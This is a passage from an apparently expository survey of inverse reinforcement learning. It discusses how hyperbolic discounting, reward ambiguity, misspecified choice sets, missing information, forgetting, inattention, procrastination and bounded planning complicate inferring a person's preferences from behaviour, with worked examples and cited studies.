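Everything so far assumes exponential discounting, where the discount factor is constant. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls fast at first and then slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what can be inferred about the preferences of someone who discounts this way from their behaviour.

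Their example is someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the health benefit a step after that gives 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naïve person joins and then never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting, so an observer who knows only that someone discounts hyperbolically doesn't have a behavioural model. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

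Skalse and Abate then build a Boltzmann-style model of each type for problems that always end after a limited number of steps. Naïve and sophisticated behaviour each determine the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly how far resolute behaviour determines the reward function, because a resolute person's behaviour in a situation can depend on when she reaches it.

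Their more worrying result covers all three types. Suppose someone wants to use the inferred reward to find the best policy under exponential discounting, perhaps because he regards the gym reversal as a weakness and wants to help her overcome it. In nearly any environment, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in her but has different optimal policies under his discounting, unless his discount factor equals the weight she gives to the next step.

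The two paths show why. Suppose she gives the next step a weight of ½, and the problem ends when she gets home. If we change $R_1$ by lowering the north path from 2 to −3 and raising the walk home from the café from 0 to 10, an outing to the north is still worth $-3 + 10/2 = 2$ to her, so her behaviour doesn't change. To a helper with a discount factor of 0.9, it is now worth $-3 + 9 = 6$, more than the 3 from going south. Under $R_1$ it was worth only 2 to him, so he can't tell from her behaviour whether to send her north or south.

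The theorem shows that such a rival always exists, but not that it is plausible. A helper who had other reasons to think she didn't care about the walk home could rule this rival out. The problem also arises only when someone evaluates her life with a discount function other than her own.

### Which ambiguities matter for the decision

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what someone will do with the reward function. The table shows each change on its own. Each step has a reward, which can depend on where the step leads.

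| Use of the inferred reward | Scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing policies in the same environment | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Planning with another discount factor | harmless | can mislead | harmless |
| Planning under other dynamics | harmless | harmless | can mislead |
| Weighing her gains against another person's | can mislead | harmless | harmless |
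| Describing which steps she enjoys | harmless | can mislead | can mislead |

In their paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate similarly suggest that if we know what we will compute from the reward function, we can treat two reward functions as equivalent when they give the same result. The observer can take several very different reward functions that fit the behaviour and work out what he would do under each. If the answer is always the same, he can stop. Otherwise he needs another assumption or data from other conditions.

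Quite ambitious predictions can pass this test. Van der Laan and colleagues show that we can predict what a person will do after she loses some of her options, such as when a platform removes a product, without knowing which of the equivalent reward functions is hers. This works because the remaining options still lead where they did before. An app that suggests a walk to the woman today can likewise use either $R_1$ or $R_2$. But the council can't predict how she will respond to the diversion until it knows how she feels about leaving the café.

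## Why good predictions do not prove the model right

So far the observer has known how the person's wants lead to her actions. In practice he has to choose a behavioural model, and the obvious way to check it is to see how well it predicts what she does. But a model can be accurate in two senses. It can predict people's actions well when combined with the reward function inferred under it, which in the notation of the opening section means that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Or it can correctly describe how wants lead to actions, which means that $f = g$.

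Good predictions don't show that $f = g$, because they test $f$ and $R_H$ together, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. For example, when half of all drivers turned left, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both fitted the data exactly, but each needed a different reward for the left-hand road. On Google Maps, a false reward for a gated road improved the predictions by making up for a mistake in the map. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* argues more generally that machine learning is good at matching the signals we observe, but that this tells us less about quantities nobody observes, such as a person's reward function.

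### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model with the right goal could be correct every day, but small errors elsewhere can bring it below 99 per cent. If she is studying for an exam and this model wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it scores 98 per cent, which is lower than the score of the model with the wrong preferences.

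Researchers often score a model by the probability it assigned to everything that happened, which is a better test than counting correct predictions but can also mislead. Suppose the enjoyment model gives studying a probability of 99 per cent every day. It then assigns the whole record a probability of $0.99^{99} \times 0.01$, or about 0.0037. Suppose the goal model gives her sitting the exam on day 100 a probability of 100 per cent, but gives studying a probability of only 90 per cent on each day before then. It assigns the record a probability of $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. The model with the wrong preference therefore scores about 125 times higher, purely because the goal model underestimates her diligence. The observer could correct this error by estimating her diligence from the data, but only if he had thought to leave it as a free parameter.

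Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as which chapters she reads, and so would eventually predict best. They answer with an example from language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word mostly treated language as a linear sequence, and models with built-in trees did worse or were never widely adopted. The tree structure seems to matter only in uncommon sentences. So we can't count on the right model of a person to predict better than a simpler one, though the example doesn't show that it will predict worse.

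More varied data would solve the problem in this example. If a shortcut to the exam result became available, the enjoyment model would wrongly predict that she would keep studying. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on "important" predictions like this one, which depend closely on what the person wants.

Their other example is harder to resolve this way. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many situations, including many that never arise. Yet most of us would hesitate to conclude that he values it, because of what we know about addiction, and wouldn't want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn this knowledge into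 a formal assumption or a test of prediction.

### The same behaviour from opposite wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) gives the general version of this problem. It assumes that the observer already knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, so he can predict her perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching her. He wants to split $\pi$ into a behavioural model $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The paper proves that he can do this with any reward function. The proof, which the paper itself calls trivial, takes $p$ to be the model in which the person follows $\pi$ whatever she wants. Behaviour therefore constrains only the pair $(p, R)$, and we can infer nothing about $R$ from it without an assumption about $p$.

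This ambiguity is much worse than the one in the previous section, where the observer knew the behavioural model and could often learn more by watching people under other conditions. Here, watching people under other conditions doesn't help by itself, because every reward function can be paired with some behavioural model that fits the new behaviour too.

Suppose a woman buys fruit rather than chocolates at the supermarket, but eats chocolates rather than fruit at a party. Each row of the table is a pair that produces exactly this behaviour.

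| Behavioural model | Fruit, shop | Chocolates, shop | Fruit, party | Chocolates, party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the better option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent: acts this way whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the worse option | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Weak-willed: takes the better option in the shop, but always eats chocolates at parties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
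| Perverse: takes the worse option in the shop, and always eats chocolates at parties | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Mindermann and Armstrong show how to construct rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs for any policy. The rational person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation, and 0 for anything else. The indifferent person has no preferences and follows the policy anyway. The anti-rational person has the rational person's rewards with the signs reversed, and always does what she likes least. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate because one half of each pair contains all the information about the policy and the other half is trivial.

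Most people would probably choose the weak-willed pair, in which she wants to eat fruit but gives in to temptation. Its opposite is the perverse pair, in which she wants chocolates everywhere. All five pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but how a helper should act depends on which pair is correct. If she is weak-willed, he should put the chocolates out of reach at parties. If she is rational, he should leave her alone, and if she is anti-rational, he should stop everything she tries to do.

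A helper who can't rule out any reward function can't protect himself by being cautious either. Suppose he has to choose one of two dishes for her, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Whichever he picks, the other might be better by 2, the largest possible difference. Tossing a coin reduces his worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy can reduce it further. Mindermann and Armstrong use a more general result from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which he loses at least half of the most he could lose.

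### Simplicity and the true pair

Scientists also find that many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this rule wouldn't eliminate the strange pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

They argue that any pair that fits the policy also gives us a program for the policy, since we only have to apply the model to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The rational pair, for example, consists of a program for the policy, a line that gives a reward of 1 for following it, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest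 possible pair.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible pair from one with the opposite rewards. We can turn the weak-willed pair into the perverse pair by putting a minus sign in front of the rewards and having the model reverse the sign again before using them, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

Mindermann and Armstrong then argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. They discuss an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true account of these people would have to give the exact size of the effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because in them the person either makes no mistakes or always does the worst possible thing. A standard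 prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so if the true pair needed 100 more bits than a degenerate one, it would be about $10^{30}$ times less likely.

The result depends on the programming language, because in an odd enough language the true pair could have the shortest program of all. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore consider only languages in which the simple steps above take little code. For those languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and that a pair and its mirror image are about equally complex. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex.

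They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions about the reward function or the behavioural model, which he can't deduce from observations. One example is that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. Another is that a choice someone later regrets was probably a mistake. Every method described so far already relies on such an assumption. Boltzmann rationality, for instance, rules out the anti-rational pair because it assumes that people usually choose better actions over worse ones. The theorem means that these methods' success at predicting behaviour can't justify the assumption, though it doesn't show that the methods fail.

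### What a perfect predictor would still lack

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view by asking what would remain unsolved if the practical obstacles disappeared. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after making any possible sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

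Suppose the table describes a doctor, including the diagnoses she misses at the end of a long shift, but doesn't mark which diagnoses are wrong. A machine that follows the table will miss the same ones. To do better than she does, it needs information about which entries are mistakes, and making the table more accurate doesn't provide that. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

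Imitation is enough to copy a skill, but Christiano is concerned with machines that have to make better decisions than any available human expert, and that requires working out what the expert was trying to achieve. He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. But he thinks they probably won't be enough for designing a city or running a company, and that describing how people depart from rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour in full. This is an unproven judgement, but Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem supports his main point, since it holds however much computing power the observer has.

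### Replies

Defenders of Occam's razor can accept that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible but deny that the true pair is more complex. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might consist of the true behavioural model and the true reward function. A degenerate pair has to contain some program for her behaviour, so in that case even the shortest degenerate pair would consist of the true pair plus a few extra lines, making it more complex.

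Mindermann and Armstrong's evidence doesn't rule this out. Human biases are complex, so the true pair needs a long program, but human behaviour may need one just as long. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to separate preferences from mistakes. That failure is weak evidence, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a complicated object, so people might have failed even if the shortest program does separate the two.

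The argument also seems to prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. We could account for the history of the universe with no initial conditions and a single law specifying that exactly this history happens, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. One answer is that a physicist who only wants to predict events doesn't care how we divide the explanation between laws and initial conditions, whereas someone inferring preferences needs the right division. But physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had started differently, which requires knowing the laws.

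This reply exposes a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that choosing the simplest pair would find the true one. For that, the shortest program for a person's behaviour would have to divide neatly into a reward function and a way of pursuing it, and it would be surprising if evolution had produced a brain like that. Even if it had, the true pair would be only slightly simpler than its mirror image, so a different, equally reasonable programming language might make the mirror image simpler.

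The problem remains even if, as another reply suggests, the observer also considers what people say they want. The woman at the party may tell a friend that she wishes she hadn't eaten the chocolates. But speaking is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes it, and the degenerate pairs fit her words as easily as her eating. If she is modelled as rational, she gets one reward for eating the chocolates and another for saying she regrets it. The observer can take her remark as evidence of a mistake only if he assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This assumption is often sensible, but it is normative. Sincere reports can also mislead if the speaker has the facts wrong. For this reason, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what people believe an AI system has done before inferring their values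 from their feedback on it.

Brain data are a better candidate, because two people with identical policies can have different processes in their brains. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases, although one reward function is exactly the negative of the other.

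If we could see that Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know which part of her brain represents the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled by function. *Learning human preferences*, an online essay, distinguishes this kind of inside knowledge from "black-box" knowledge of what someone would do in any circumstances. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that turns a snapshot of it into beliefs, preferences and biases. The example of Alice suggests it would help somewhat. Brain data can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, and may allow weaker normative assumptions, but the observer still has to assume something about which processes count as wanting.

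A third reply is that people infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, but take it as evidence that people share normative assumptions. The reply is therefore consistent with their theorem, and it suggests a practical way round it, which is to find out what people assume about each other and build that into the model. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we would adopt such assumptions to find out what people want so that we can satisfy it, not to predict people better.

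Relying on assumptions that people share seems the most useful of the replies, but people agree only up to a point. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values can even depend on the order of the questions. People can also agree and still be wrong. Still, nobody needs to settle the hard cases to reject the anti-rational pair, which treats people as always choosing what they want least, and an assumption that people everywhere share may be enough for many everyday decisions.

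One way to make the assumptions more specific is to give some choices more weight than others. Steinhardt and Evans mention the view that people's choices are closer to their true values when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried the options out. If so, predicting what someone would choose after enough reflection is sufficient, though it is still difficult to turn this idea into a safe and workable algorithm. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's later programme, which starts instead from "partial preferences". Each consists of a simple comparison, such as A being better than B, and the mental model the person was using when she made it. A procedure then combines these preferences into a single ranking of possible histories of the world. Both proposals need normative assumptions about which choices or comparisons should count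 and how much. Researchers who try to learn the behavioural model from data need such assumptions too.

The most radical reply is that sometimes there is no true pair to find. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. A brain may contain many processes that influence behaviour, none of which is clearly the person's reward function. Someone would then have to decide which processes a helper should serve and which to correct, and more facts about the brain would not settle this.

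If this is right, some preferences have no true reward function $R^*$, and for these preferences there is no truth to measure an inferred reward function against. There may well be no fact about whether the woman "really" wants to eat the chocolates at parties, or whether the wish she has in the shop should count for more. But that doesn't make every pair equally good. She doesn't want to be burnt by the oven, and a helper who used the anti-rational pair would get this wrong.

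## Where simple models of people go wrong, and the models that repair them

An observer who rejects the anti-rational pair still has to choose among many models of a roughly sensible person. Most methods use a simple one, in which the person knows her options and how the world works, forgets nothing, plans as far ahead as she needs to, and makes only random mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and an observer whose model doesn't include that mistake will take it for a preference.

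### Options the person did not have

The exponential models compare the action someone chose with the actions she could have chosen instead. The observer sees her choice but usually has to guess the alternatives. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if the observer wrongly thinks an action was available to her, he may conclude that she strongly wanted to avoid it.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but it looks so dull that she never notices it, so her purchase can't tell us which pack she would prefer. Suppose an observer thinks she saw both packs, at first considers either preference equally likely, and expects her to choose the pack she prefers 73 per cent of the time. After one purchase he is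 73 per cent sure that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts. After three he is 95 per cent sure, and more purchases of the same pack will make him surer.

Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the observer's list of options differs from the real one, and by whether the best option across both lists was open to the person. They simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a grid with lava patches and a goal, and a robot that infers her rewards from the route using the wrong list of options. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that has the right list. A negative loss means the wrong list happened to help.

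| Observer's list | Was the best option open to her? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually did no harm. The 0.04 and −0.04 are exact opposites because, if she would choose the same route from either list, swapping the real list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. An observer who is as likely to add options as to leave them out therefore loses nothing on average in these cases.

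The bottom row contains cases where the observer infers the opposite of the person's preference. Suppose a woman can get to work only by a 60-minute bus or a 70-minute bus, and she takes the faster one. The observer doesn't know about the slower bus, and he thinks she could have taken a 20-minute train, but the train doesn't stop near her. She has picked the slower of the two options on his list, so he concludes that she likes long journeys. In the simulated version, the person chose the slightly less dangerous of two bad routes. The robot left the other bad route off its list and added shorter, safer ones, so it inferred that she wanted long walks through lava. The largest loss in this row was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above. That case accounts for about half of the 2.06 average over 24 cases, so the average is very rough. But the reversal happens whenever the option she chose is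 the worst one on the observer's list.

If she does something that isn't on his list of her options, he knows the list is wrong. Otherwise he may see no sign of the error. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, because the inference can't reverse if the list includes the worse options she rejected. This is sensible for the bus error, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the list was already too long. There he needs to find out what she noticed, perhaps by asking her.

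Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. They also tried one realistic bias, in which a person takes "goal" to mean the place where a route must end and so considers only routes that finish there. She never thought of a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so she demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. The robot's loss was 0.67.

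### Information missing from the record

The woman who walked to the closed café knew less than the observer assumed, but people can also know more than the observer does. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The hospital's records leave out blood pressure. An observer who has only these records and assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ will conclude that B's reward is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and that the doctors treat a quarter of patients wrongly. A machine that acted on this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

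The fault shows up as different actions in situations that look identical in the record, but careless doctors would produce the same pattern. Benac and colleagues say the choice between the two explanations depends on whether we trust the record or the doctors more.

Their own method assumes the doctors had good reasons for their actions. It infers a single reward function from the record in the usual way, holds it fixed, and then looks for the smallest extra reward for each patient that would make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The size of these extra rewards indicates how much information may be missing. In simulated navigation tasks, the size was 1.1 or 1.2 when the expert knew one hidden fact and 2.7 when she knew two independent ones. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

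The method was also applied to real intensive-care records of treatment for dangerously low blood pressure. With everything in the record, the usual method matched 63 per cent of the treatments, and the extra rewards had a size of 5.6. With only the time, it matched 55 per cent, and the size was 13.7. Adding the extra rewards raised the match to about 90 per cent in both cases. Large enough patient-specific rewards would also fit a careless doctor's actions, so the better match isn't good evidence that the doctors knew something the record lacks. The method can't recover the missing information, and is more useful as a warning that a record may be too thin to support any conclusion about what doctors want.

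### False beliefs, forgetting and inattention

Steinhardt and Evans also mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may think it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects. Suppose the trouble of taking the pill lowers her utility by 1, a cure raises it by $h$, and she believes the pill works half the time. She takes it if $h/2 > 1$, so when we see her take it, we learn that $h > 2$. An observer who uses the true probability, zero, can explain her behaviour only by supposing that she enjoys taking the pill.

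The repair is to use the probabilities she believes in Bellman's equation instead of the true ones. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer these beliefs about the dynamics from behaviour. But different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. A cure worth 4 that she expects half the time has the same appeal as a cure worth 8 that she expects a quarter of the time. An observer could separate beliefs from rewards by first watching her in a task where he already knows what she wants, such as a game with a clear score, as long as the same beliefs apply in both settings. He could also tell her the facts. If she then stops taking the pill, she had probably been mistaken about it, whereas someone who wanted the side effects would keep taking it.

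A person can also act on a false belief because she has forgotten something. An observer who watches someone repeatedly forget and reset her passwords might, in another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, infer that resetting passwords is what she is trying to do. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model forgetting in a simulated maze. The simulated person can look into a room to see an object, and then has to walk to whichever of two exits shows the same object. At each step she may lose each of her memories of it, with a fixed probability. Zhu and colleagues computed the best policy for each rate of forgetting:

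- With perfect memory, she takes one look and goes straight to the right exit.
- With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting, she stays for several looks.
- With a 70 per cent chance, she sets off, forgets, and comes back to check.
- When she forgets everything at once, she doesn't bother to look and picks an exit at random.

An observer who assumed perfect memory could easily take the return trips as a sign that she likes the room. Zhu and colleagues instead estimated the rate of forgetting from her movements. After 100 steps, their estimates were off by less than 0.01 on average. Partway through one run, rates of 0.4 and 0.6 were both still plausible, because they can lead to similar actions. A simulated assistant that used these estimates learned to leave alone people with good memories, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell very forgetful people where to go.

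This assistant was given what the person wanted, how the maze worked and how forgetting happens, so it only had to infer which of eleven forgetting rates the person had. Zhu and colleagues show that we can infer someone's limitations when we know their preferences, which is easier than inferring both.

Limited attention produces similar errors. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate a driver on a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, where the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. Before setting off, she chooses which objects to think about by weighing how much each would improve her driving against the effort of keeping it in mind. Habit may also affect her choice. For example, she may ignore ice because she learned to drive in southern California. She then plans perfectly for a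 world containing only the objects she chose. If she leaves out the ice, she drives straight over it, and an observer could easily conclude that she doesn't mind ice or even likes it.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for and found a scenario where a false liking for ice fails to predict the driver's behaviour. They gave the IRL method her true rewards for everything else and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust her discount factor and the randomness of her choices. The resulting driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver used two icy patches between the cones about equally often, while the inferred one used the first and mostly avoided the second. In this scenario the observer can tell that something is wrong, because none of the rewards he considered fits her behaviour. But we can't infer from a single scenario, chosen for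 this purpose, how often he could detect such an error.

Banerjee and colleagues then estimated the habits themselves from the simulated behaviour of 1,000 drivers, again taking the rewards as known. They recovered habits about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that a driver attends to parked cars whatever her habits are, so the habit has little effect on what she does.

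### Putting things off

Steinhardt and Evans consider Alice, who has nine days to do the tedious task of writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later gets a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. An observer knows the utilities of working and relaxing and wants to infer $R$. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

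A perfectly rational person would write the paper on day 1 if $R$ is greater than 1, and never otherwise. Boltzmann rationality still makes a run of idle days look like indifference. A Boltzmann-rational person who cares about the paper values waiting as if she would act perfectly from tomorrow on, which makes waiting almost as good as working today. She therefore waits with a probability of about one half each day, and the chance that she waits six days in a row is about 1 in 64. If she doesn't care, and chooses consistently, she waits every day. An observer who at first thought the two possibilities equally likely would be 98 per cent sure after six idle days that she doesn't care.

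Now suppose that Alice discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$, that she is naïve about it, and that $R$ is 2.6 and arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny cost of delay, working today is worth

$$-1 + \frac{2.6}{2} = 0.3$$

to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth

$$-\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2.6}{3} \approx 0.37.$$

She makes the same comparison every morning and decides to start tomorrow. On day 9 she can't put it off any longer, and 0.3 is better than nothing, so she works. The paper was always worth more than twice the trouble of writing it. A sophisticated person with the same reward and the same discounting would write it on day 3, because she would foresee that if she waited, she wouldn't start until day 6.

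Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference for two observers. The first assumes that Alice is rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six idle days, he is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the work. When she finally writes it, he explains the whole sequence as noise, and his estimate of $R$ returns to little more than its starting value, so he has learned almost nothing about what she wants from nine days of watching her. The second observer allows that she may discount hyperbolically, by an unknown amount, and he never becomes confident that she doesn't care. By day 7, an assistant that reasoned like the first observer might have taken the paper off her calendar, even though she needed prompting to write it.

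The first observer could have noticed his mistake. He treats Alice as erratic, but she consistently puts the work off every day until the deadline. If someone moved the deadline and she moved the work with it, random noise would be an even worse explanation.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Alice considers the whole future but gives too little weight to most of it. Other people don't look that far ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models someone who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. In its main example, a figure in a maze wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The figure searches for a route until it has used up a randomly drawn search budget, guided by a rough estimate of distance that ignores the doors. As a result,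 it sometimes uses a key too early and can no longer reach the gem it wants.

In one animation, the figure wants the red gem. It uses a key on the first of two doors in the way, without having collected the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the figure foresees every consequence and so would hardly ever open a door that puts its own goal out of reach. As soon as the first door opens, he wrongly lowers his probability for the red gem and raises it for the yellow one, the only gem still within reach. At that same moment, the 18 people whose answers the researchers analysed recognised that the figure wanted the red gem, and so did an observer who used the limited-search model.

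Across 16 animations, the limited-search model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's average judgements, higher than those of any simpler model. When the figure just took a false step and corrected it, the limited-search model did slightly worse than the two simpler models that allow only for mistaken actions. In a second experiment, the figure stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and sometimes misspelled it, building "paer" for "pear", and people again inferred the intended goal despite the mistake. The comparison gives the limited-search model an advantage, because the researchers designed the animations to contain the kinds of mistake it allows and fitted its parameters to people's answers. But the Boltzmann model's error about the red gem, which the limited-search model avoided, was an error about the figure's actual goal, not just a disagreement with the viewers.

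How far ahead people look may also depend on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. A standard IRL method assumes that people add up rewards over the entire future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that share one reward function, then fitted a rule that mixes them according to the situation. Each policy explicitly adds up rewards over a different number of steps, for example between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds on the motorway, and uses a learned estimate for later rewards.

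The table gives the percentage of people's actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes it hadn't seen.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| IRL with varying foresight | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Varying the foresight improved prediction by about ten percentage points, but it changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than retraining the same model did. The rewards from the two IRL methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, compared with about 0.8 to 0.88 between two training runs of the same method.

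This result suggests that a rough model may be enough, since two quite different assumptions about planning led to similar preferences. But nobody knows these participants' true rewards, so both methods may share an error. With a correlation of 0.75, the methods could also disagree about the few actions that matter most, such as stepping out in front of a car. It is also unclear whether the method measures people's actual foresight. More anxious participants showed less variation in inferred foresight, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people had scored. On the motorway, their estimates of how each person's foresight changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs.

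### People who are still learning

The models so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. Someone new to a film service may try many genres before she discovers that she enjoys thrillers most. An observer who assumes that her early choices reflect settled tastes will mistake exploration for preference. He may notice that her later choices differ from her earlier ones, but a real change in taste would look the same.

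When someone is still learning what she likes, what an observer can infer from her choices depends on how she learns. Suppose he assumes only that she eventually does almost as well, on average, as if she had always chosen the best option. He can then find out what she likes best by guessing that it's whatever she chose last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for single repeated choices, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her own loss while learning. But they also prove that he can't count on learning how much she likes the other options, however long he watches. If she tries comedies a few times and gives them up, she may find them slightly worse than thrillers or unbearable, and her later choices don't show which.

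The observer can do better if her choices gradually approach Boltzmann rationality under her true rewards, because she then keeps choosing the worse options at a rate that shows how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple method that finds the rewards under which her choice frequencies so far would be exactly Boltzmann-rational. Suppose she prefers thrillers to comedies by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, but she chooses at random for her first 100 films and only then starts picking thrillers 73 per cent of the time. The method puts the gap at 0 after 100 films, about 0.88 after 1,000 and about 0.98 after 10,000, as the effect of the early choices slowly fades. However, the observer has to know $\beta$, and few people will watch 10,000 films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a similar guarantee for matching her choice probabilities, but haven't proved it.

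### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

A real person may be ignorant and impatient at the same time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built models of people who may have false beliefs and may also be time-inconsistent, as Alice is. They used these models to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together from the same choices. If $b$ stands for what someone believes and $k$ for how steeply she discounts, Bayes' rule gives

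$$P(R, b, k \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R, b, k)\, P(R, b, k).$$

To infer what she wants, the observer adds up these probabilities over every combination of beliefs and discounting, so he doesn't have to decide first whether she was mistaken or impatient.

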